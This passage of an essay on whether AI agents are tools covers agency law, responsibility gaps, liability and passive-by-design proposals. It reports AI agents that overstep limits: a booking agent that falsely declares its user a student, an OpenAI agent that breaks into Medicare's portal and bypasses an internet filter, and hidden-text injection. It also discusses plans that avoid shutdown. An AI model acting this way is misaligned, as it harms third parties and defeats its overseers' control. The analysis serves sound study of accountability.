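These criteria may seem to exclude too many actions. A carpenter who hits his thumb did not foresee it, does not endorse it and could not stop the hammer in time, yet he did hit his thumb. The philosopher Donald Davidson explained such cases in *Agency* (1971) by arguing that an action is mine if I meant to do it under at least one description. If I deliberately spill my coffee, thinking it is tea, I have still spilled the coffee, since I meant to spill what was in the cup. A defender of the extension view could say that Maya meant to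 start the agent, so she made the false declaration even though she did not know it.

But meaning to set something going isn't enough to make the result one's own action, since an employer doesn't personally perform everything his staff do on his instructions. When Davidson's coffee drinker tips the cup, nothing between her hand and the floor selects where the coffee goes. Nor does a carpenter's hammer select what it hits. But something between Maya's request and the declaration selected one of several ways to meet the budget, so it makes sense to ask whether she foresaw, endorsed or could have prevented that selection.

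The extension view is therefore true of some of an AI agent's actions and false of others, even when they follow from the same prompt. It is most accurate when the user gives detailed instructions or checks each step that matters, and becomes less accurate as she leaves more to the agent. People buy AI agents in order to leave things to them, so the view is hard to use in defence of comparing agents with knives.

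### What the law of agency would say

The law has had rules for centuries about people who act on behalf of others, and those rules do not require the act to be the other person's own. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006 and American courts often consult, defines a principal as a person who agrees that someone else, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, provided the agent also agrees.

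An agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has said and done. This includes steps that the task requires or normally involves. He may also have apparent authority, which protects outsiders. If the principal's conduct gives an airline good reason to believe that he acts for her, the law can hold her to the ticket he buys, even if she had privately told him not to buy it. The range of acts that his authority covers is called its scope.

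Suppose Maya had used a human travel agent. Booking the direct flight would clearly fall within his actual authority, and booking the train from Porto probably would too, if he reasonably believed she cared more about the deadline and budget than the route. He could not reasonably believe she wanted him to falsely claim she was a student. The airline might still be able to treat her as its customer, and if she learned of the lie and flew on the ticket anyway, a court might find that she had ratified the purchase (accepted it after the fact). Sending her passport to a stranger would be outside any authority she had given him.

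Agency law can therefore bind a principal to an act that someone else chose. The extension view leaves out this possibility, and tools such as canes don't require a doctrine of apparent authority. But the *Restatement* does not extend the doctrine to software. Its commentary states that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways that nobody anticipated. The *Restatement* adopted something like the extension view well before language models could book a trip.

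American contract law reaches a similar result in a different way. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions. So if the software had bought the Porto ticket without waiting for Maya's approval, she would probably still have a contract. This is a sensible rule for airlines, which can't investigate how each customer came to buy a ticket. It settles who pays when software does something unexpected, without requiring anyone to believe that Maya chose the train.

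### Where AI agents fit the law badly

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), legal scholar Noam Kolt applies agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents to AI, mainly to identify what tends to go wrong when one party acts for another. An agent usually knows things that the principal does not, such as which fares were available. It also needs some discretion, because specifying every step could take the principal as much work as doing the job herself. And it may serve someone else's interests, which is why the law imposes a duty of loyalty on human agents.

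All three problems arise in Maya's booking. She did not know about the declaration, she had left the choice of fare to the software, and the operator's instruction to show partner hotels first may have put the operator's interests ahead of hers. A human travel agent with such a secret arrangement would probably have breached his duty to her. The software has no such duty. If anyone owes it to her, it would have to be the operator, whose instructions she has never read.

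Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and lawsuits, the usual remedies principals have with human agents, may work poorly for AI. A travel agent who wants to keep his commission and his licence has reason not to lie to an airline, but software earns no commission and loses nothing in a lawsuit. Monitoring is difficult when an agent very quickly makes large numbers of decisions that people cannot interpret. Maya could read a travel agent's three emails to the airline, but she is unlikely to read a record of several hundred clicks.

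The legal test of authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court can ask a travel agent why he thought Maya would accept a train, and compare his answer with what a competent colleague would have thought. Courts could adapt this test to software by asking what a reasonable human assistant would have inferred from her request, without deciding whether the software believed anything. The adapted test would give much the same results as before for the Porto ticket and the false declaration. It would be less helpful with the hidden text, because a human assistant would never have seen white letters on a white page.

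Kolt recommends new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that agents take account of more than their users' interests. The label that Amazon wanted Perplexity to send would be a modest step towards visibility, since it would identify the visitor to a website as an AI agent. A record of where each instruction came from would help Maya more. An investigator could then see that the request for her passport came from a hotel-comparison page, while the false declaration followed from her own budget.

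## Who answers for harm that no person chose?

A record of every instruction could show that nobody chose the false declaration on Maya's student fare, but it could not show who should answer for it. Answering for a harm can mean taking the blame, explaining it or paying for it, and a person may owe one of these without the others. Some philosophers have argued that certain machines cause harm for which nobody can justly be blamed.

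### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual, written or unwritten, determines who had control. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect an explosion.

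Matthias then imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so no engineer could have predicted what it would do. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors, so the mistake is not a flaw that an engineer overlooked. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. Society can give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

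The developer of an AI agent is in a slightly better position than the lift's manufacturer, because the model on sale is usually the one the developer tested. But the agent will encounter files, web pages and other agents that no tester saw.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a worse case, in which an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow looks for someone to try:

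- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, blaming them for its choices is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of 2007. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for a decision he did not control.
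- **The machine.** Holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer that people could take seriously.

He believes a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Matthias's lift lacks predictability, while Sparrow's weapon lacks goal-lessness as well. Sparrow's case is therefore closer to the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

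### Is there really a gap?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for people who think the gap can't be closed and "deflationists" for people who think existing institutions can handle the problem. It counts Matthias as a fatalist, which is a little unfair because he ended by calling for changes to moral practice and legislation.

The simplest reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that someone who deploys a machine he can't predict usually knows that he can't predict it. Sparrow's own comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers supports this. He says that both are autonomous enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to be blamed. Yet in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. His conviction didn't depend on what any particular child went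 on to do.

Sparrow could reply that this doesn't make Lubanga responsible for each death, and that the relatives of the dead are owed an answer about those deaths. That seems right, but a law against deployment can still deter people, because a person decides whether to deploy.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a mirage. On its account, an AI system can bear no responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who designed, deployed and operated the system. That conclusion follows only if there is always some responsibility to assign. One of Matthias's examples suggests otherwise. A technician on Earth steers a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody did anything wrong, and the public bears the cost.

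Matthias is less convincing about statistics. He grants that a manufacturer might know that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, but dismisses this as no guarantee against errors. Such statistics may not help us decide whom to blame for one stranded executive, but they are very useful for deciding who should pay, because a manufacturer that knows how often its lifts strand people can insure against the claims and include the cost in the price.

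Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose closing the gap by having a person in high office agree in advance to take responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, in return for the prestige of the post. Someone could then be held responsible, as Sparrow requires, though that person might not deserve punishment.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, letting a machine choose could spare a doctor the blame for a decision with no good answer. This reasoning doesn't apply where the right choice is obvious, such as staying out of somebody else's computer.

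Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of this debate repeats an older dispute about how far responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Courts can order someone to pay before that dispute is settled.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when Medicare's statistics portal blocked its access to some information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

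Documents released to parliament on 23 November gave more detail. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Without an account or password, the agent made the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The documents also corrected an account from September, when the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the agent's contact with three other public bodies "entirely normal". The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

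OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it was sent.

So far nobody has answered in court for the break-in. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also says that the agent broke no current law, but the police did not go that far and no court has tested the claim. A prosecution would be difficult because, under Australia's Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime only if a person intended the access and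 knew it was unauthorised. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI did.

OpenAI has had to answer to politicians, mostly for its silence about the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches. Both acknowledged that reporting was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government also had to explain why its own systems had not detected the intrusion.

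The responsibility gap covers only part of this case. No person chose the break-in, but people at OpenAI knew about it for four weeks before they told the Australian government, and a duty to report could apply to them without any theory of machine agency. It was also clear whom to ask, because OpenAI had developed the agent and was also running it. The case therefore avoids a problem raised by Mukherjee and Chang (2025), who argue in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that liability rules falter because control over AI agents shifts among the people and systems involved.

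### A computer that was loaded

In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, although it has not published the full report. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require companies to report incidents and would create a regulator with power to penalise them. It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

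Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Like the gun slogan, this directs attention to the person holding the weapon. But a developer can't check whether a model will break into a website as easily as a gun owner can check whether a gun is loaded. The comparison supports punishing a company that didn't test its model, but gives much weaker support for punishing one that tested carefully and found nothing.

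The proposed offence allows for this because it requires only reasonable steps. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted the harm or that the model had a mind. In OpenAI's case, they might argue that it was unreasonable to run an agent with internet access and reduced safeguards when staff had noticed agents using unauthorised message boards the month before.

### Products, animals, employees and companies

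Existing law has several ways to make a party answer for harm it did not choose. The table only outlines them because the details vary by country.

| Model | Rule | Fact that makes the rule sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | The manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defect, even if it was careful | It designs and tests the product, and can spread the cost across its customers |
| Dangerous animal | The keeper of a tiger pays for any harm it does; the keeper of a tame animal traditionally pays only if he knew it was dangerous | People know the dangers of each species, and the keeper chose to have the animal and can confine it |
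| Employee | The employer pays for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job | The employer directs the work and profits from it, and the employee can also be dismissed, sued or prosecuted |
| Company | The company itself pays or is convicted, and courts treat certain people's decisions as its own | It has assets, and people who can lose money or their posts run it |

The facts behind the product rule are largely true of AI agents, since developers design and test them and charge for their use. It is harder to say what counts as a defect. A kettle that shocks its user is plainly defective, but an agent that behaves well a million times and then breaks into a website could have the same design as every other copy.

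The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with part of this difficulty. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning. The preamble says that a manufacturer whose design lets a product develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect once the claimant has shown that one is likely.

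Unpredictability can still help a manufacturer, because in member states that have kept this defence, it escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work. The customer records that the clerk's AI agent deleted were business data, so his company could not claim for them. Services Australia could not have claimed either, because the directive protects only individuals and OpenAI had not put its internal agent on the market. A separate EU proposal would have made it easier to sue over AI on the basis of fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

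Animals behave more like AI agents than kettles do, because they have goals and can surprise their keepers. The keeper of an escaped tiger pays for the injuries it causes, even though he never chose whom it would bite. But people have known for thousands of years what tigers do, whereas a new model may have abilities that nobody has yet observed. The rule for tame animals may therefore fit better, since it depends on what the keeper has learned about the animal. After the Hugging Face attack, a developer can hardly claim not to know that such agents sometimes break into other companies' systems. An agent's keeper is also harder to identify. A tiger usually has one keeper, while Maya's booking agent had a developer, an operator and a user, who each controlled something different.

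The employee model works well for deciding how far an employer's liability extends. An employer is generally liable when an employee does her job in a forbidden way, but not when she abandons it for some purpose of her own. The Medicare agent was still looking for figures on medical spending when it broke in, so a court that used this model would probably hold OpenAI liable.

The rest of the employment model fits AI agents less well. An employer is usually liable only for a wrong that the employee committed, and an AI agent can't commit one because it has no legal duties to breach. It also can't fear dismissal or prison as an employee does. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether people would hold every version of a machine responsible for what one example did. That would make little sense as punishment, but it might make sense as prevention,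 because copies of a model share the same faults. OpenAI could withdraw its internal model entirely after the Hugging Face attack, whereas an employer whose employee steals can't retrain everyone who had the same education.

The company model would make the AI system a legal person. An AI agent has no money unless somebody gives it some, so a developer could put a risky system into a legal shell with almost no assets and leave victims to sue the shell. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) still finds it useful to hold an AI system accountable when no owner can be found. For example, if an abandoned agent still had money in an account, a court could seize the money. Where the owner is known, as in the Medicare case, personhood adds little. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can achieve the same practical results by attributing an AI system's conduct to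 people or companies.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin combine parts of these models. They point out that many laws, including much of criminal law and parts of copyright, apply only to someone who acts with a certain intention. AI programs, at least current ones, do not have intentions as humans do. A company could therefore avoid liability by giving a program work that it could not lawfully give an employee.

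Ayres and Balkin's solution is to use objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do or foresee, regardless of intent. Courts have long applied such standards to people. A driver who causes an accident because he wasn't looking has to pay for it, even if he meant no harm. With AI, the people and companies behind the program would have to meet the standards. In copyright, for example, they propose that a company could claim fair use if it had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement. Courts would not examine each infringing output.

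Ayres and Balkin's proposal works whether or not AI agents are passive, since a company can be careless with a chainsaw or with an agent. Their description of AI systems as agents "without intentions" is more debatable. Gervais and Nay cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed strategies, and list factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. In the Medicare case, the agent's response to being refused would be evidence that its conduct was intentional. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, a court could decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care without that evidence.

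### What strict liability can and can't settle

Strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault, removes even the question of reasonable care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would gain 3 by releasing an AI agent. Reasonable precautions cost 2 and leave a 2 per cent chance that the agent does 100 of damage to strangers. If the company pays only when it is careless, it takes the precautions, expects to pay no damages and releases the agent:

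3 − 2 = 1

The strangers bear an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, so society as a whole loses 1. Under strict liability the company bears that loss itself:

3 − 2 − 2 = −1

It therefore keeps the agent in the laboratory. Nobody has to predict what the agent will do on a given day or decide whether it has goals. Strict liability makes passivity largely irrelevant to compensation, because the same rule can cover a kettle, a tiger and an AI agent.

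Whether a technology is passive still affects how well the rule works. The company has to estimate the 2 per cent, which is hard for a system unlike any before it. The damage may also exceed what the company can pay. If the company has assets of only 20, its expected payment falls to 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, and releasing the agent is profitable again. Compulsory insurance would help, if insurers could work out a premium. Legislators also have to decide whether the developer, the operator or the user should pay, and that should depend partly on who could have restricted or stopped the agent.

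Strict liability would also have accomplished little in the Medicare case. Albanese called the direct effects minor, so there was little to compensate. His government was angry that an agent had entered a system without permission and that OpenAI had not said so for weeks. Rules about access and reporting would address those complaints better than damages would.

Responsibility is even harder to assign for crimes that require intent. A person who lies to an airline to get a cheaper fare may be guilty of fraud, but when Maya's agent told that lie, neither she nor the operator meant to deceive anyone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could in this way commit a crime for which no one is responsible. Legislators can create offences that don't require intent, as many countries have done for selling unsafe food, or punish companies for failing to prevent harm, as Australia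 may do. A court that convicted a developer under Australia's proposed offence would be punishing it for inadequate safeguards, without finding that anyone had broken into the portal.

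## Can AI be kept passive by design?

"AI is a tool" is a poor description of the agent that got into Medicare's portal, but it can also be a proposal about what to build. If developers built only inert, predictable systems that had no goals and offered no resistance, they would make comparisons with older tools accurate.

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue, mainly on ethical rather than safety grounds, that developers should build AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help people flourish and, in Margaryan's paraphrase, "not as proxies for human agency". On their account, people decide what is worth doing and which ways of doing it are acceptable before they use the tool. They think work gives people achievement, friendship and self-esteem that a guaranteed income could not replace, so machines should take over degrading or dangerous tasks but not work in general.

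A tool in their sense need not be inert or predictable, since they accept that AI systems run without human guidance beyond a certain point and that designers can neither fully control nor predict the results. But their idea of a tool is stricter than passivity if it requires people to choose the means as well as the end. By that standard, Maya's booking agent was not a proper tool when it claimed she was a student. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out most of what makes AI agents useful.

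Ober and Tasioulas also draw a warning from Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature, able to carry out a complicated task for a master but not to deliberate about goals. Aristotle admitted that observers could not tell these people from anyone else, and Ober and Tasioulas think he insisted on their existence because his ideal community needed them. A company that needs an agent to be both resourceful and obedient might likewise be too quick to believe it has one.

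### Advice without action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with superintelligent AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would score well. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driving to the driver. He thought this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", in a passage quoted in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*

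Tool AI of this kind would be inert, because nothing happens until somebody acts on its advice. It would also be non-resistant, at least directly, because it has no means of disabling its off switch. It would not be fully goal-less, because it still searches for whatever maximises the quantity. It would not be fully predictable either, because people would use it for advice they could not work out themselves.

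*Tools versus agents* describes a system that is asked how to prevent human suffering and offers two plans: cure all diseases, or kill everyone. Any reader would reject the second plan, but the reader is the only safeguard, and a bad step in a long plan may look much like the others. Maya, for example, approved her booking without seeing the false declaration. When someone acts on every recommendation, there is in effect no difference between the tool and an agent.

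### Why customers might prefer agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform tools, so people will choose them. A person who has to approve each step slows the system down. An agent can also choose which searches or experiments to run next, and so learn more than a system that waits for someone to supply the data.

How much time approval adds depends on which steps need it. In a hypothetical task of 200 steps, an agent that takes three seconds per step finishes in 10 minutes. If a person spent 30 seconds approving every step, the task would take 110 minutes. But Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions in its sample as irreversible. At that rate, about two of the 200 steps would be irreversible, and approving only those would add one minute.

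The agent could therefore keep much of its speed even if people had to approve every step that cannot be undone. But those steps can be hard to recognise beforehand. The command that deleted the customer records looked like routine tidying, and some harms, such as reading a stranger's medical file, involve no deletion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Karnofsky for the Singularity Institute, said that tool AI would be hard to build and that it was not obvious developers would or should build it. Karnofsky had pointed out that IBM's Watson, which answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily display its best answers with a score for each. But tools can also be turned into agents, and Yudkowsky was right about what developers would do, since they have mostly turned models that produce text into agents since then.

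### Many small services

According to K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), researchers have usually pictured superintelligence as a single mind pursuing a goal, an idea borrowed from idealised models of human decision-makers. Drexler proposed getting the same abilities from a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and then stops. For Maya's trip, one service might list fares and another compare hotels, and Maya would choose from the options.

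An AI service built for one short task can have a goal, but the goal is small and ends with the task, so staying on would do little to advance it. The service does nothing between requests. A service that only lists fares is also much easier to test thoroughly than an agent with a browser and a payment card. The design therefore aims mainly at predictability and non-resistance, by limiting what each part does and for how long.

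The programs in the Flash Crash also had narrow tasks, and their interaction caused the harm. A customer can also write a short program that gives a set of services one overall goal and passes each one's result to the next. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* raises a related objection, that people could use the methods behind well-behaved AI to build misaligned agents. It also quotes Drexler's reply that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". His services offer an alternative to general agents, but he did not claim that nobody would build such agents.

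### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who directs research at the Montreal non-profit LawZero, wants to remove the goals from the AI model itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and be able to do nothing except report probabilities. The method has four main steps:

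1. **Separate claims from facts.** If a document says that a drug is safe, the system treats "someone wrote that the drug is safe" as the observation. Whether the drug is safe is a separate question, and the system has to explain why the author wrote what he did instead of imitating him.
2. **Weigh theories.** A "world model" generates theories about what caused the observations. It gives each theory a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ × *P*(data | theory), where *L* is the theory's length in bits. Short theories that fit the data therefore count most. Adding 10 bits of hidden agenda to a theory would divide its weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, unless the theory then fitted the data better.
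3. **Average the answers.** An "inference machine" answers a question by averaging what all the theories predict, according to their weights.
4. **Block risky actions.** When another AI system proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate is above a set threshold.

The averaging matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory with weight 0.9 puts the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent, while a theory with weight 0.1 puts it at 30 per cent. The average is

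0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309

or about 3 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the software blocks the action. A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would have let it through.

This is the only one of the designs that aims at all four parts of passivity. The system does nothing between questions and keeps no memory of earlier ones, and its training never rewards it for making anything happen. Each question has one correct answer given the data, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. A system without preferences also has no reason to avoid being switched off. But in practice, a neural network can only approximate the correct answer, and the plan's first stage adapts existing language models, which developers have already trained to imitate and please people.

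### What the 2026 proof covers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the plan into a formal argument. Its central requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, in which the system learns from a fixed set of data and what happens after people use its answers never affects the training.

They then prove that, under stated assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm while a guardrail checks its answers, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If that took 30 particular errors, each with an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all 30 would be 10⁻³⁰. But real errors are seldom independent, because one gap in the data can cause many, so the proof needs assumptions about how training behaves.

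The proof leaves out misuse and honest mistakes, and it measures safety against what the data support, which may not be the truth. It also sets requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions. So far the case for the design is mostly mathematical. In late July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

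### Putting the predictor in a loop

Bengio and his co-authors warned in 2025 that a user could turn their system into an agent, even by accident. A program that repeatedly queried it for an agent's next command and ran the result would reproduce the loop in the clerk's agent. The program and the predictor together would then have a goal, even though the predictor itself would still have none.

LawZero is now working on its own agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a design in which a separate program, the scaffold, receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. The predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before anything important happens. This design has an advantage over today's agents because people can read the goal in the scaffold's code.

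This arrangement does not make the system passive again, however. If the scaffold requests the plan most likely to succeed, an accurate predictor may give a low score to any plan in which someone switches the system off halfway. A scaffold that picked the highest-scoring plan would then tend to select plans that prevent the shutdown, as Russell's coffee-fetching machine would. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking for plans could reintroduce such subgoals even if the system was not rewarded for them. The guardrail would have to classify interference with the off switch as a harm and detect it in unfamiliar forms.

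### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can also influence events simply because people read its answers. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 20 per cent chance of failure, depositors stay calm and the forecast is accurate. If it publishes 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money, which makes that forecast accurate too.

A common way to grade forecasts is by squared error. When a published probability *q* is accurate, its average penalty is

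*q*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*(1 − *q*)

This comes to 0.16 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. A developer who trained the system on how its published forecasts turned out would therefore reward it for causing the bank run, without ever mentioning banks. Gwern lists this among the problems with question-answering systems, because changing the world can make it easier to predict.

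Consequence-invariant training removes that reward, but it doesn't determine which of two accurate forecasts to publish. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 asking the predictor what would happen if somebody deleted its answer unread. But people do read the answer, and publishing it may make it inaccurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes leaving the choice to a separate search procedure, so that training grades the predictor on accuracy alone. Somebody still has to write the rule that the search follows, and a rule such as "prefer the less harmful forecast" is a preference about outcomes, though one that people would have chosen and could inspect.

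### Demand for agents, and the pauses of 2026

Companies are adopting agents quickly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported in August that 40 per cent of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. These figures are stronger evidence for Gwern's prediction that customers will prefer agents than for his claim that agents will outperform tools. Firms may be buying agents in the hope of later gains, or because their competitors are.

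Developers have also restrained agents by pausing training. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

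In September an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it was pausing other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

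OpenAI's September pause ruled out tool use, which temporarily limited its best models to something close to Karnofsky's design. This shows that a developer can do this even when customers want agents. But the companies acted after their agents had caused trouble, they decided for themselves when to resume, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. A competitor that carried on would have gained from the pauses.

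### Tools by policy

An AI system that is passive by policy stays passive only as long as people maintain the limits, whereas a knife needs no upkeep to stay passive. For such a system to be comparable to a tool, software outside the model would have to prevent its output from leading to action unless a person decided to allow it, and that person would need enough time and information to refuse. The limits would also have to apply inside laboratories, since the agents that reached Hugging Face and Medicare were running internally at OpenAI. Developers would have to stop rewarding models for their effects on people, including the current practice of training chatbots on their users' approval.

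To keep a model passive, its developer would also have to prevent customers from running it in a loop. The developer can try to do this while the model runs on its own computers, but not after publishing the model for anyone to copy. Competitors would have to accept the same limits, probably because the law required it, or the firms that kept to them would lose customers to those that didn't.

Nobody has met all these conditions for AI in general, but an organisation can come close for a single use. Suppose a hospital runs a model that can only estimate the probability of a tumour from a scan. If a radiologist examines each scan before she sees the estimate, the hospital can reasonably treat the model like other diagnostic equipment, testing it on past cases and holding the radiologist responsible for the diagnosis. If the hospital later lets the model order biopsies, it has to check again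 whether the model is still comparable to diagnostic equipment.
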